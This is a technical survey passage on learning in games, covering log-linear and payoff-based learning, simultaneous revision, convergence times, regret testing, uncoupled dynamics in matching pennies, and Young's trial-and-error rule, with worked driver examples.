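If the second agent applies logit choice to the actions within reach, the agents spend most of their time at (U, R), where the payoff is 9, rather than at (D, L), where it is 10. To leave (U, R), the second agent must give up 9 to move to M, then forgo the 9 it could get by returning to R in order to move on to L. The total resistance is 18, compared with 10 for the way back.

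In Marden and Shamma's binary version, the agent picks one reachable alternative at random and makes a logit choice between that and its current action. At M, an agent that draws L compares 0 with 0, so the second step has no resistance. Leaving (U, R) now has resistance 9, and (D, L) is stable. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and Pavel, 2018) restates the two conditions for this result. An agent must be able to get from any action to any other in some number of steps, and every step must be reversible.

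### Comparing two of one's own payoffs

The binary version still needs the payoff of an action the agent hasn't taken. In the payoff-based version in Shamma's slides, the driver tries the action instead. Each driver has a benchmark road and payoff. Each day she picks a road at random with small probability ε, and otherwise takes her benchmark road. At the end of the day she makes a logit choice between her benchmark payoff and today's. If she chooses today's, today's road and payoff become her new benchmark. She has received both payoffs herself, and drivers don't have to take turns. Marden and Shamma proved that only the potential's maximisers are stochastically stable under this rule too.

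However, the experiments have to be rare. If two drivers try a new road on the same day, each one's result depends on the other's trial. Memories also go out of date. Suppose a driver was alone on her road at a cost of 1, and then another driver joined her and raised her cost to 2. At T = 1, she replaces the remembered payoff with the new one with probability 27% each day, which takes about four days on average. At T = 0.2, it takes about 150 days. Until then, she compares the other road with a payoff she can no longer get. Drivers should therefore leave enough time between experiments for such memories to be corrected, and more time at lower temperatures.

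Rare experiments make learning slow. If ε is 1%, it takes about 67 days on average before any of the three drivers tries the road she doesn't usually take. Under the original rule, somebody compares both roads every day.

In *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, Chapman, Leslie and colleagues study agents that watch one another's actions and estimate the average payoff of every action profile from noisy observations. These agents reach an equilibrium in any potential game, but the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of agents. With two roads, three drivers have 8 profiles to learn about, and 20 drivers have over a million. By contrast, a payoff-based driver needs to remember only one road and one payoff, however many other drivers there are.

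### When everyone revises at once

Turn-taking matters because drivers who revise at the same time can all make the same move. If all three drivers are on the left road and revise on the same day, each expects the right road to be nearly empty, so they probably all move there. The next day they probably all move back. The table gives the calculated share of days on which all three are on the same road, for three ways of deciding who revises.

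| Temperature | One driver revises each day | Each driver revises with probability 1/2 | Every driver revises every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 8.2% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 7.7% | 99.6% |

When all drivers revise every day, lowering the temperature makes matters worse. The pattern breaks only when a driver mistakenly fails to follow the others, which splits the group. Under logit choice, such mistakes become less likely as the temperature falls.

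The middle column illustrates a theorem from *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) about jobs that choose among machines and prefer lightly loaded ones. If any group of jobs may revise together, and there is one job too few to fill all the machines equally, every profile is stochastically stable. The drivers' game is the case with two machines and three jobs. The two drivers who share a road are each indifferent about moving, so sometimes both move and join the third. Neither driver has made a mistake, so lowering the temperature can't prevent this.

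Penna also measured how bad outcomes can get by the heaviest load on any machine. With ten machines and jobs of different sizes, this load can be 1.8 times the optimum in the worst equilibrium. When one job revises at a time, log-linear learning never does worse than 1.5 times the optimum in the long run. When any group may revise together, the worst stable outcome can approach 10 times the optimum, which is much worse than any equilibrium, because jobs crowd onto the same machines. Where agents instead share the cost of a link and so benefit when others use it, Penna found that simultaneous revision still selects the optimum, provided that all the agents travel between the same two points and one link is strictly cheapest.

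Having all agents revise at once can change how often each profile occurs without changing the average number of agents playing each action. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies agents who all revise in every round, in games made up of two-player potential games between neighbours. If the agents fall into two groups and interact only across them, the expected number playing each action is the same as when they take turns. For example, two drivers choosing between two roads average one driver per road under either schedule. But they share a road half the time at every temperature if both revise every day, and 27% of the time at T = 1 if they take turns.

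Marden and Shamma found conditions under which only the potential's maximisers are stochastically stable even when agents revise simultaneously. In the three-driver game, making revisions rare is enough. If each driver revises with probability 10%, the bottom row of the middle column falls from 7.7% to about 0.9%. If this probability goes to zero along with the temperature, the time all three drivers spend on the same road also goes to zero. Hasanbeig and Pavel combined simultaneous revision with the binary rule, which speeds up learning, but their agents must still know what payoff the trial action would have given.

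Simultaneous revision is harmful in only some potential games. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied games with a random potential in which all players choose exact best replies at once. They proved that with two players and many actions, play almost always falls into a cycle of two profiles, as when two drivers swap roads every day. With three or more players, their simulations usually reached an equilibrium quickly. The three drivers do badly partly because their payoffs are so symmetric that they all want to make the same move.

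### How long it takes

Lowering the temperature, like lowering a uniform mistake rate, sharpens the long-run prediction but lengthens the wait for it. Suppose two agents play the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, revising one at a time. Starting from A, they take about 44,000 revisions on average to reach B, the convention with the higher potential, at T = 0.1, and nearly a billion at T = 0.05.

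Earlier work described this trade-off through the mixing time, the time a process takes to get close to its long-run distribution from the worst starting point. For coordination games on networks, the mixing time can grow exponentially with 1/T. If every agent has a dominant action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mixing time stays below a bound that doesn't depend on T. Auletta and colleagues proved that both patterns persist when all agents revise at once. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies how agents in the slow games behave before the process gets close to its long-run distribution.

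A short mixing time helps little if the long-run distribution is poor, as it is at a high temperature. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, addressed both problems and proved the first time bound for log-linear learning in general potential games. They assume that one randomly chosen agent revises per round and sees the payoffs of all its actions, that payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1, and that each of the N agents has A actions, with A at least 4. The aim is an expected potential within δ of the maximum.

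Their proof first makes the temperature low enough for the long-run distribution to be within δ/2 of the maximum. Let Δ be the gap between the highest potential and the next highest. If a single profile is best, 1/T has to be about

log(4A^N/δ) / max(δ/2, Δ).

The proof then bounds the mixing time at that temperature. The agents are close enough to the long-run distribution after

(25N²A⁵ / 16π²) × e^(4/T) × [log log A^N + log(1/T) + 2 log(4/δ)]

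rounds. The factor e^(4/T) matters most. With the temperature above, it is roughly 4A^N/δ raised to the power 4/max(δ/2, Δ).

If δ/2 is below the gap Δ, the exponent is the constant 4/Δ, so the new bound is polynomial in 1/δ and in A. If δ/2 is larger than the gap, the exponent depends on δ and the bound is no longer polynomial. Earlier bounds grew exponentially with 1/δ and covered only special classes, such as routing games or games with interchangeable agents.

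A polynomial bound can still be enormous. With three agents, four actions each, a gap of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, it is about 10^72 rounds, for a game with only 64 profiles. Halving δ multiplies the bound by more than a million, and adding a fourth agent multiplies it by more than a trillion. A gap of 0.2 is also generous, since the gap would average 1/65 if the 64 potentials were random numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that the agents get there but doesn't predict when. Maddux and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so they leave open how much of the bound is slack.

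In general, some exponential dependence on N is unavoidable. Suppose every profile has the same potential except one, which is higher. Nothing guides the agents towards that profile, so they must search a set that grows exponentially with their number. This search is avoidable when the agents are interchangeable, because only the number choosing each action matters. Twenty drivers choosing among four roads have about a trillion profiles, but there are only 1,771 possible combinations of how many drivers take each road. For such games, Maddux and colleagues proved that a slightly modified rule has a bound that is polynomial in N as well.

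The binary version needs two payoffs per round instead of A, and its bound is only eight times as large. Maddux and colleagues ask whether this means two payoffs are enough or both bounds are loose. Neither bound covers the payoff-based version, in which agents must also wait for one another's experiments.

### Noisy payoffs and noisy messages

Maddux and colleagues extended their result to agents who misread their payoffs by a small amount. The agents still come close to the maximum, but the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the noise, with a factor that grows exponentially with N. For more than a few agents, the guarantee is therefore useful only when the noise is very small. A similar result holds for agents who follow log-linear learning most of the time and otherwise pick an action uniformly at random.

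Noise can also affect what agents hear about one another. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents who choose between two actions and want to match their neighbours, but learn their neighbours' actions through unreliable messages. If each message is wrong with probability p and agents average over many messages before revising, the long-run formula still holds, with T replaced by T/(1 − 2p). When one message in ten is wrong, agents behave as if the temperature were 25% higher, which a designer can offset by lowering T.

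If an agent acts on a single message from each neighbour, the formula generally fails, though it remains a good approximation at high temperatures. Lowering the temperature can't remove these errors. For example, two agents who each copy the last message they received will mismatch 10% of the time even at a temperature near zero. Repeating the messages helps, and Akyol and Vasconcelos proved that as the number of repetitions grows, the long-run behaviour approaches that of agents who average.

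## Matching pennies: reaching an equilibrium in which players must randomise

Matching pennies, unlike a potential game, has no pure equilibrium where play can settle. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Whoever loses would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin, which earns each of them 1/2 on average. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker face much the same problem.

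Suppose each player picks the best reply to the other's last choice, starting from heads and heads. The mismatcher moves to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher moves back to heads, and the matcher follows again, so after four rounds both are back at heads. Each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, as it would if both players tossed fair coins. But anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every choice and win every round against either player.

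Smaller adjustments do not bring the players to equilibrium. Suppose each player keeps a probability of heads and, in each round, adds to it 5% of heads' payoff advantage over tails, given the other's current probability. If the matcher's probability is 1/2 + u and the mismatcher's is 1/2 + v, these advantages are 2v and −2u. So u rises by 0.1v while v falls by 0.1u, and u² + v² grows by exactly 1% per round. The two probabilities circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and their distance from it doubles every 139 rounds until one of them hits 0 or 1. With smaller steps, they still drift outward, but more slowly. Each probability's average over a lap stays close to 1/2.

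The average strategy may be enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium. But Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average neural-network strategies. A player who has to face opponents now also needs the current strategy to be good.

### Regret and the equilibria it leads to

A player's regret for an action is the average payoff she would have had by always playing it, with the others' choices unchanged, minus the average payoff she got. After t rounds, player i's regret for action b is

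r_i(b) = (1/t) Σ_s [U_i(b, a_−i(s)) − U_i(a(s))],

where the sum runs over the rounds s = 1, …, t. In the four-round cycle, the matcher wins two rounds, and always showing heads would also have won two, so she has no regret. The two drivers in the background section who switched roads together every morning each have a regret of 1/2, because either of them would have had a road to herself every second day by staying put.

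Some rules remove regret in the long run whatever the other players do. One is what Young calls unconditional Regret Matching, which uses the regrets just defined.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret brings the average strategies close to equilibrium. Matching pennies counts as zero-sum because its payoffs always add up to 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the players' incentives. Suppose the matcher has averaged 0.52 per round and the mismatcher 0.48, and neither has a regret above 0.01. Then no action earns the matcher more than 0.53 against the mismatcher's average strategy, and no action earns the mismatcher more than 0.49 against the matcher's. If they played these average strategies against each other, their payoffs would add up to 1, so their possible gains from deviating would total at most 0.53 + 0.49 − 1 = 0.02, the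 sum of the two regret bounds.

In other games, low regret guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over action profiles in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and always make the same choice, with each of the three coming up a third of the time. They tie every round, and always playing any one action would also break even on average, so neither player has any regret. Yet a player who is about to play rock could work out that the other is too, and would do better to play paper.

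A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because no player wants to change her action even after learning which one the distribution has picked for her. To reach this smaller set, players have to track regret separately for each action they used, such as how much better paper would have done in the rounds when they played rock. For players with only two actions, the two conditions are the same.

### Why no simple rule finds every Nash equilibrium

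Low regret does not stop the strategies in use from cycling. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that a broad class of rules cannot avoid such failures. In their model, time is continuous and player i changes her mixed strategy at the rate

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; U_i),

where x lists everyone's current mixed strategies. F_i is smooth, involves no chance, and uses nothing about the past except x. Because it contains only player i's own payoff function, the rule is uncoupled. Otherwise F_i can be anything, and players need not even try to raise their payoffs.

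Hart and Mas-Colell considered only games with a single equilibrium, which ought to be the easiest to learn. They required strategies to converge to the equilibrium from every starting point, and small deviations from it to shrink exponentially. They proved that, for certain games, no uncoupled rule can meet both requirements in that game and in all games with nearly the same payoffs.

One such game has three players in a ring. Each shows heads or tails and wins 1 if her choice differs from that of the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 50%. Suppose player 3's prize for winning with heads rises to 1.5. She is then willing to randomise only if player 1 shows heads with probability 60%, so in the new equilibrium player 1 is at 60% and the others are at 50%. A learning rule that converges to equilibrium must keep player 1 at 60% when the others are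 at 50%. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and her rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so she must also stay at 60% in the original game whenever the others are at 50%.

Other prizes give the same conclusion for any probability near 50%, and for the other two players. So no player corrects her own deviation. In the matrix of derivatives that describes the motion near equilibrium, the diagonal entries measure how each player's rate of change responds to her own strategy, so they are all zero. These entries add up to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. Disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. Because the sum is zero, the rule fails to make all disturbances die out.

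This argument depends little on the ring. In matching pennies, too, the mismatcher's payoffs determine how often the matcher must show heads, so a matcher who does not know those payoffs has no reason to return to 50%. The exception is when the players know that their game is zero-sum, because each can then work out the other's payoffs from their own. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge for some special families of games like this.

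They also point out that a player who knows the current strategies and her own payoffs can tell whether she is playing a best reply. Players are in equilibrium when each of them is doing so, yet, oddly, this information is not enough for them to reach one.

The theorem does not cover players who randomise or remember past rounds. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) allows both, with memory limited to the last R rounds, for any fixed R. Still, no such rule makes the players' strategies converge in every game, even approximately. Suppose R = 10 and both players have shown heads in each of the last ten rounds. If they are playing matching pennies with fair coins, this is a coincidence that occurs about once in a million rounds, and the matcher should keep tossing her coin. In another game, the mismatcher prefers heads whatever the matcher does, so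 the matcher should show heads. Her payoffs and her record are the same in both games, so she must act the same way in both, and in one of them she is wrong. She keeps making this error because such runs recur.

Players can succeed if their memory holds something other than the latest rounds. In Hart and Mas-Colell's solution, they search at random until they have repeated a block of choices whose frequencies leave nobody with much to gain by changing strategy. They then keep that block in memory and randomise with its frequencies forever. This requires them to see one another's actions.

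### Regret testing

In the same year, Foster and Young published a rule that combines random search with this kind of memory and needs only a player's own payoffs. They describe it in terms of hats and telephone calls.

Each player has a hat full of tickets, each marked with an action. In every round she draws a ticket, plays that action and puts the ticket back, so the hat fixes her mixed strategy. Occasionally the phone rings, and while she is talking she picks an action at random, with all actions equally likely. After a long "day" of s rounds, she works out her average payoff when she was not on the phone and, for each action, her average payoff when she played it during a call. She estimates her regret for each action by subtracting the first average from the second. If any estimated regret exceeds a tolerance τ, she picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance of being picked.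 Otherwise she keeps her hat for another day.

Suppose the players of matching pennies use hats with ten tickets and the tolerance is 0.05. Each hat allows 11 mixtures, so there are 121 pairs, and both players are content only with the pair in which both hats are fair. They do not approach this pair gradually. If the matcher's hat is fair and the mismatcher's contains 70% heads, the mismatcher has no regret, because she would win half the rounds on average whatever she did. But the matcher could have won 70% of the rounds by always showing heads, so she discards her fair hat. The players reach equilibrium only when both redraw on the same evening and both happen to draw fair hats. If their daily averages were exact and they picked all hats with equal probability, this would take about 230 days on average.

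Real averages are noisy, and the players don't know when they have reached equilibrium, so a run of bad luck can make a player with a fair hat believe that she has regrets. With calls in 10% of rounds and days of 30,000 rounds, these false alarms are rare enough that both players have fair hats on more than 90% of days in the long run. With days of 10,000 rounds, false alarms break up the equilibrium after about three weeks, and both players have fair hats on fewer than 10% of days. The longer days are clearly better, but 230 of them take about seven million rounds.

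Foster and Young proved that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late date. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Play is therefore near equilibrium most of the time but does not converge, because false alarms keep occurring. Hart and Mas-Colell suspected that players who see only their own payoffs and use a rule that never changes could not do much better, because they have to keep experimenting even at equilibrium.

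The rule avoids the impossibility theorems because it involves chance, and because a player's hat comes from an earlier random draw that cannot be inferred from the last few rounds. If the players slowly lengthen their days and tighten their tolerances, their strategies converge in probability to the set of equilibria. *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (Germano and Lugosi, 2007) extended the rule to almost all games with any number of players. It added a small chance that even a contented player redraws, and a version of this modified rule achieves the convergence with probability one described in the background section. The players must still agree on when each day begins and ends and on the parameters they use.

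Foster and Young proved their theorem for settings far more demanding than those in the example. For matching pennies with ε = 0.1, these include a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with more than 54,000 tickets, one phone call in about 77,000 rounds, and days of roughly 7 × 10^17 rounds. At one round per second, a single day would last longer than the present age of the universe. These settings are sufficient but not necessary, so we can infer little from them about how long players would really need.

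Cautious proofs are only part of the reason for the slowness. Because the search is blind, players have to draw suitable hats at the same time, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as players or actions are added. Germano and Lugosi found that the time their bounds allow for reaching an ε-equilibrium grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent at least proportional to the total number of actions of all players. The number of rounds needed to reach an approximate correlated equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of that total. For more than a handful of players, then, these methods could reach only the weaker, correlated equilibrium in a reasonable time.

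### Learners that follow a trend

Players can also use memory instead of chance to approach an equilibrium, at least when they are already near it. The players described earlier, who adjusted their probabilities of heads by 5% of the payoff advantage, slowly spiralled outwards. If each instead responds to the advantage plus its change since the last round, as if the recent trend were about to continue, they spiral inwards, and their distance from equilibrium halves about every 137 rounds. This happens because each player begins to turn back before the other has moved too far.

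Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium — Except When They Do*, call such rules higher-order because the player keeps track of more than her current strategy. They proved that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all her actions, some uncoupled higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. The same rule works if the payoffs change slightly. In a simulation of the three-player ring, play converged even when only one player followed the trend and the other two adjusted in the ordinary way.

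But no single setting of these rules works for every game. If a linear rule of this kind succeeds in the ring, multiplying one player's payoffs by some positive number makes it fail, even though the equilibrium stays the same. Toonsi and Shamma's theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not how players could find them without knowing the game. The players in their model also see what every action would earn against the others' current mixed strategies, which is far more information than the result of one round.

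Settling on a mixed equilibrium is also not always desirable. Two people who want to make the same choice have two good pure equilibria and a mixed one in which they often make different choices. Toonsi and Shamma showed that learning rules can keep the players at the mixed equilibrium only if the rules are inherently unstable. Such a rule may fail to find the best action even when each action's payoff is fixed.

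### How fast players can learn from single payoffs

Suppose now that each player sees only the payoff she received in each round, as the commuter does. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the exploitability gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's current strategy. In matching pennies, the gap is |u| + |v|. If one player shows heads 60% of the time and the other 45%, the gap is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

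Under bandit feedback, the average strategies in a zero-sum game can approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the gap. Fiegel and colleagues proved that the best possible rate for the current strategies is slower. It is T^(−1/3) for the mean gap and T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to rare large errors.

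Their proof uses a small game in which the row player does not know the sign of a number c. The table gives the probability that she loses the round.

| | Column player plays L | Column player plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays U** | 2/3 − c | 1/3 + c |
| **Row player plays D** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Let c be either 0.05 or −0.05. In equilibrium, the column player plays L half the time in both cases, but the row player plays U about 59% of the time if c is positive and 43% if it is negative, so she has to find out which it is.

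She can learn this only from the rounds in which she plays U. If the column player plays L with probability 1/2 + d, then U loses with probability

1/2 + d/3 − 2dc.

The closer one player is to equilibrium, the more plays the other needs to tell the two cases apart. When the column player always plays L, d is 1/2, and U loses 62% of the time in one case and 72% in the other. The row player can then tell which case she is in after about 240 plays of U, with a 5% risk of error. When d is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and she needs about 680,000 plays. When the column player is exactly at equilibrium, U loses half the time in both cases, so she can never tell.

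The rates follow from a short calculation. Suppose both players must be within about T^(−a) of equilibrium after T rounds. Then d can be at most about T^(−a), and the row player must determine the sign of c when c is just as small. This takes on the order of 1/(dc)² plays, or T^(4a). Since she has only T rounds, a can be at most 1/4.

If only the mean gap matters, the column player can help by playing L with certainty in a fraction T^(−a) of the rounds, which raises the mean gap by about the same amount. There are T^(1−a) such rounds, and the row player needs about 1/c² = T^(2a) of them, so a can be as large as 1/3. This doesn't help with the root mean square gap, which gives too much weight to these rare large departures.

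All of this depends on the row player not seeing the column player's choices. If she could see them, she could estimate each cell of the table separately, no matter how close the column player was to equilibrium, and the rate would return to about T^(−1/2).

Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2023 that the strategies in use can approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/8) with high probability, and they improved this to T^(−1/5) in 2025. The table below shows how much the exponent matters. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing the rates.

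| What approaches equilibrium | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | T^(−1/2) | 10 thousand |
| Strategies in use, mean gap | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Strategies in use, root-mean-square gap | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Strategies in use, 2025 high-probability result | T^(−1/5) | 10 billion |
| Strategies in use, 2023 high-probability result | T^(−1/8) | 10 million billion |

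Fiegel and colleagues also gave two algorithms that match their limits, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. In the first, both players explore in some rounds by running a standard low-regret algorithm, whose average strategies approach equilibrium. In all other rounds, they play the averages found so far. To get the best root-mean-square rate, they explore in round t with probability t^(−1/2). After a million rounds they have explored about 2,000 times, and the quality of their averages depends only on those rounds.

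Both players have to explore in the same rounds, so they share one random number, drawn before the game starts. Fiegel and colleagues concede that the players are therefore not truly uncoupled in the usual sense. The algorithm also has to compute averages, which one might want to avoid, and the players learn nothing from most of their rounds.

The second algorithm gives each player a small penalty for deviating from the uniform strategy, in which all actions are equally likely. The penalty stops the strategies in use from cycling and draws them towards a single point. In matching pennies that point is the true equilibrium, which is itself uniform, but in most games the penalty shifts the point away from the equilibrium. With a penalty of weight τ, the shift is of order τ and the remaining error after T rounds is of order 1/(τ√T). The two balance when τ is about T^(−1/4), which gives the best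 possible root-mean-square rate.

This algorithm needs neither averages nor a shared random number. But the players must know T in advance to set the penalty, and they get the full guarantee only near the end. Fiegel and colleagues tried letting the penalty shrink over time but could not prove that the strategies would converge. Starting new copies of the algorithm with longer and longer horizons, and gradually moving from each copy to the next, would remove the need to know T. But the players would have to switch between copies in the same rounds, so they would need a shared random number again. It is an open question whether they can have a guarantee at every round without a shared random number.

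*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the T^(−1/4) rate to players who choose from a continuum, such as all the ways to divide a budget. The guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average. The players go through phases, the nth lasting about n³ rounds. In about half the rounds of a phase, a player uses the running average of the strategies her algorithm has proposed. In the other half, she shifts this average by a fraction 1/n² towards a randomly chosen test point. She divides the difference in payoff by the size of the shift to estimate which direction would improve her payoff. After n phases, or about n⁴ rounds, the gap is of order 1/n.

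These players can learn from such tiny shifts because they see the exact payoff to the pair of strategies they used. In matching pennies, they would learn the average result of a 60% strategy against a 45% one, rather than just whether they won a single round. Maiti and colleagues therefore caution that their rate is not directly comparable with rates for players who see only the result of one randomly drawn action.

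## Young's trial-and-error rule: finding a pure equilibrium without seeing anyone else

A mixed equilibrium is hard to learn from payoffs because they keep varying even when nobody changes strategy. At a pure equilibrium payoffs stay the same, so if an agent repeats its action and earns something different, another agent must have changed its action. Agents looking for a pure equilibrium can therefore learn from one or two rounds, whereas regret testing has to average payoffs over thousands of rounds.

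### Experiment rarely and keep what pays more

Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) proposed a very simple rule of this kind in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*. Each agent has a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff. With probability 1 − ε it plays its benchmark action, and the payoff it receives becomes its new benchmark payoff. With probability ε it experiments with a random action. If the experiment yields a higher payoff than the benchmark, the agent adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks. Otherwise it returns to its benchmark action.

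They proved that this works in weakly acyclic games, the class for which Chasparis proved convergence of learning automata. From every profile in such a game, at least one path of single-agent improvements leads to a pure equilibrium. For any probability below 1, if experiments are rare enough, the agents play a pure equilibrium with at least that probability at every sufficiently late date. Marden and colleagues give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

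| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |

From (M, L), the column player gains by moving to C. The row player then gains by moving to U, the column player by returning to L, and the row player by returning to M. Players who always chose their best reply would repeat this cycle forever. But at (M, C) the row player can also gain 0.1 by moving to D. The column player then gains by moving to R, and (D, R) is an equilibrium. Because the row player experiments at random, it tries D as often as U. With ε = 1%, players who start at (M, L) take about 4,000 rounds on average to reach the equilibrium.

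Marden and colleagues also simulated 1,000 drivers on a small road network. Each driver could take an upper or a lower route, and each route had one road with a fixed cost of 1 and one with a cost of k/1000 when k drivers used it. A link with zero cost let drivers use both variable-cost roads. In equilibrium everyone does so, at a cost of 2 each, although splitting evenly between the two original routes would lower this to 1.5. With ε = 0.25%, nearly all the drivers were on the equilibrium route within 10,000 rounds. On average, about two drivers experimented per round, so the rule worked even though experiments were not rare across the group.

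Noisy payoffs are a bigger problem, because a lucky draw can make a bad action look good. In a version designed for this case, agents average their payoffs over long phases and switch only if another action did better by a set margin. In the simulation with noise, each phase lasted 500,000 rounds, or more than 1,300 years for someone who commutes once a day.

### Where the simple rule fails

Outside weakly acyclic games, agents who improve their payoffs one at a time can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the two players in matching pennies can also pass. If both pass, each gets 2. If only one passes, she loses 1 and the other gets nothing. The only pure equilibrium is for both to pass, but players who start by playing their coins never reach it this way. Passing alone is worse than losing, so a player who has just lost can gain only by turning her coin over.

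The players can still escape if they both try passing in the same round, which happens with probability ε²/9. However, two experiments are also enough to break up the equilibrium. If one player tries a coin, the other gets −1 for passing alone, and −1 becomes her benchmark payoff. If she then experiments with a coin in the next round, she gets 0, which is now an improvement. Both kinds of transition have resistance 2, so making experiments rarer doesn't help. As ε approaches 0, the players have passing as their benchmark action only about 16% of the time.

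*Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) widened the class of weakly acyclic games to suit agents who experiment whenever they are not playing a best response. Such agents could reach a pure equilibrium in the passing game. The loser might switch to passing even though it lowers her payoff, and the other player's best response would then be to pass too.

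How much this failure matters depends on how common weakly acyclic games are. Young described their structure as fairly special, but they include some large families. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* reports that all games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move are weakly acyclic. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, studied games in which no player is ever indifferent between two of her actions and the number of players n is large compared with the number of actions each has. Among such games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not weakly acyclic is at most e^(−cn), for some positive constant c, but potential games are extremely rare, with a share of at most e^(−cn2^n).

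The simple rule is therefore nearly always good enough for a large game drawn at random. But real games are not drawn at random, and someone who doesn't know the game can't check which class it belongs to.

### Four moods

Young's rule, published in the same year, drops the requirement of weak acyclicity. It distinguishes passive errors, such as keeping to a road that other drivers have made slow, from active errors, in which an agent tries an action that is no better than its usual one. Under both Young's rule and the simple rule, the agent responds to an active error by rejecting the experiment. After a passive error, the agent just lowers its benchmark payoff and carries on under the simple rule, but may start a search under Young's.

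Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is content, watchful, hopeful or discontent. A content agent experiments with probability ε, choosing one of its other actions at random. Watchful and hopeful agents always play their benchmark action. The table gives the agent's next mood based on how its latest payoff compares with its benchmark payoff. Benchmarks stay the same unless the table shows a change.

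| Current mood | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, experimenting | Content | Content | Content, adopts new action and payoff |
| Content, not experimenting | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content, adopts new payoff |

A discontent agent picks one of its actions uniformly at random. It then becomes content with probability φ(u, ū), where u is the payoff it has just received and ū is its benchmark payoff. If it becomes content, the action and payoff become its new benchmarks. Otherwise it keeps the old ones and picks again.

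It is natural to let φ rise with u and fall with ū, but the theorem requires only that φ stay between some positive number and 1 minus that number. An agent may therefore stay discontent after an excellent payoff or settle for a poor one. Talebi found in simulations that when a game has several pure equilibria, the choice of φ can influence which one the agents usually play.

The commuter becomes watchful after a slow drive on her usual road. If the next day's drive is normal, she forgets the slow one. If it is slow again, she tries roads at random until she settles on one. Young uses a one-day wait for convenience and notes that any fixed number of periods would work.

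### From both playing A to both playing B

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the background section, suppose both agents are content with action A and a payoff of 0.5. The table shows the quickest way for them to reach the equilibrium, where both play B. Brackets give the benchmark action and payoff.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | First agent afterwards | Second agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
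| 1 | B, A | 0.8, 0 | Content (B, 0.8) | Watchful (A, 0.5) |
| 2 | B, A | 0.8, 0 | Content (B, 0.8) | Discontent (A, 0.5) |
| 3 | B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | Watchful (B, 0.8) | Content (B, 0.2) |
| 4 | B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | Discontent (B, 0.8) | Content (B, 0.2) |
| 5 | B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | Content (B, 0.2) | Content (B, 0.2) |

The first agent makes the only experiment, in round 1. It raises his payoff but lowers the second agent's, and after a second bad round she starts searching. In round 3 she picks B by chance and settles for 0.2. This lowers the first agent's payoff below the 0.8 he was used to, and he becomes discontent too. In round 5 he also picks B by chance and settles. With other random draws the search takes longer, but it needs no further experiments unless the agents settle somewhere other than the equilibrium.

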